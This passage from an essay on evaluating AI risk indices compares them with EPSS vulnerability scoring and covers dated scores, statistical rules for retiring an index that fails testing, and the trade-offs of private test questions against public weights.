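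The scores need dates because either EPSS or CVSS can look better or worse depending on which day's score a researcher uses. For example, a week after its publication in December 2025, the flaw CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% and a CVSS score of 9.9. By day 30, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, while the CVSS score that Martinuz and Ceravolo used came from a different provider and was 8.8, no longer high enough for selection. The flaw entered the catalogue in March 2026.

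By version 4, EPSS's makers were recording attacks on around 12,000 flaws a month, so they could refit the model and test it within weeks, which is not yet possible for any AI index. Old versions also remain available for comparison, and the documentation for Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* shows current scores from versions 3, 4 and 5 side by side.

### When to retire an index

Artificial Analysis often retires tests, but a publisher also needs a rule for retiring a whole index. Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its index is a more useful comparison "than any other metric in existence today". It names no result that would make it withdraw this claim, so it can keep revising the index without the index ever failing.

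Retiring an index after one failure would be harsh, because an index that orders 75% of pairs correctly would still fail the specimen test for the cyber index about one time in five. If the publisher retires an index only after two failures in a row, an index that accurate has a 4% chance of being retired after two years, and a useless one has a 91% chance. Over five yearly tests, the accurate index's chance of being retired grows to about 13%, assuming its accuracy stays the same and the yearly results are independent. A publisher may find that acceptable, or may allow an appeal with a larger test.

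When a publisher revises an index, the failures of earlier versions should appear beside the new version's result. If a publisher replaces a useless index after each failure with another useless one, there is a 21% chance that at least one of the first five versions will pass. The publisher can also raise the pass mark. To keep the overall chance of a false success near 5%, a third version would need 18 correct pairs out of 23 instead of 16. A good index would reach that mark less than half the time, so a publisher that keeps revising needs more data.

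A publisher has to withdraw a claim that repeatedly fails testing. An index that doesn't predict break-ins may still summarize test results accurately, and its publisher can keep it under a name without "risk" in it. A harder case is an index that predicts harm but never does so better than a simple baseline. There is little reason to maintain an index of 20 tests if a ranking by general capability predicts harm just as well.

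### Secret questions and public weights

Publishers can make gaming harder by hiding part of the index. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers, but the weights are public. Developers can see that FrontierCode counts three times as much as AutomationBench, so they know which skills to work on, but they can't train on the private questions.

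Less of EPSS's method is public, but it can still be tested rigorously. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the data, model or source code, but lets anyone download the scores for any past day. Those scores were enough for Martinuz and Ceravolo to test EPSS. Each archived file also identifies the model version, so they could confirm that it had not changed during their study. An outsider testing whether an index predicts harm needs dated scores and an independent record of outcomes, but not the weights.

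Public weights matter for other reasons. A reader needs them to see how the publisher has valued one harm against another, or why a model's score rose. Secret weights would also make it easy for the publisher to favour a sponsor. For a risk index, where some of the disagreement is about values, these are strong arguments for publishing the weights and hiding the questions.

Keeping questions private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find the faulty ones, and the secrecy is incomplete because a tester who uses a developer's own service has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of its AA-Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models do about equally well on the sample and the private set. If a later model does far better on the sample than on the private set, its developer probably trained on the sample. A publisher could also release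 each set of questions after retiring it. Training on them would no longer help, and other researchers could still find out which old scores were wrong. Releasing questions about making weapons would be dangerous, so an auditor would have to check those scores instead.
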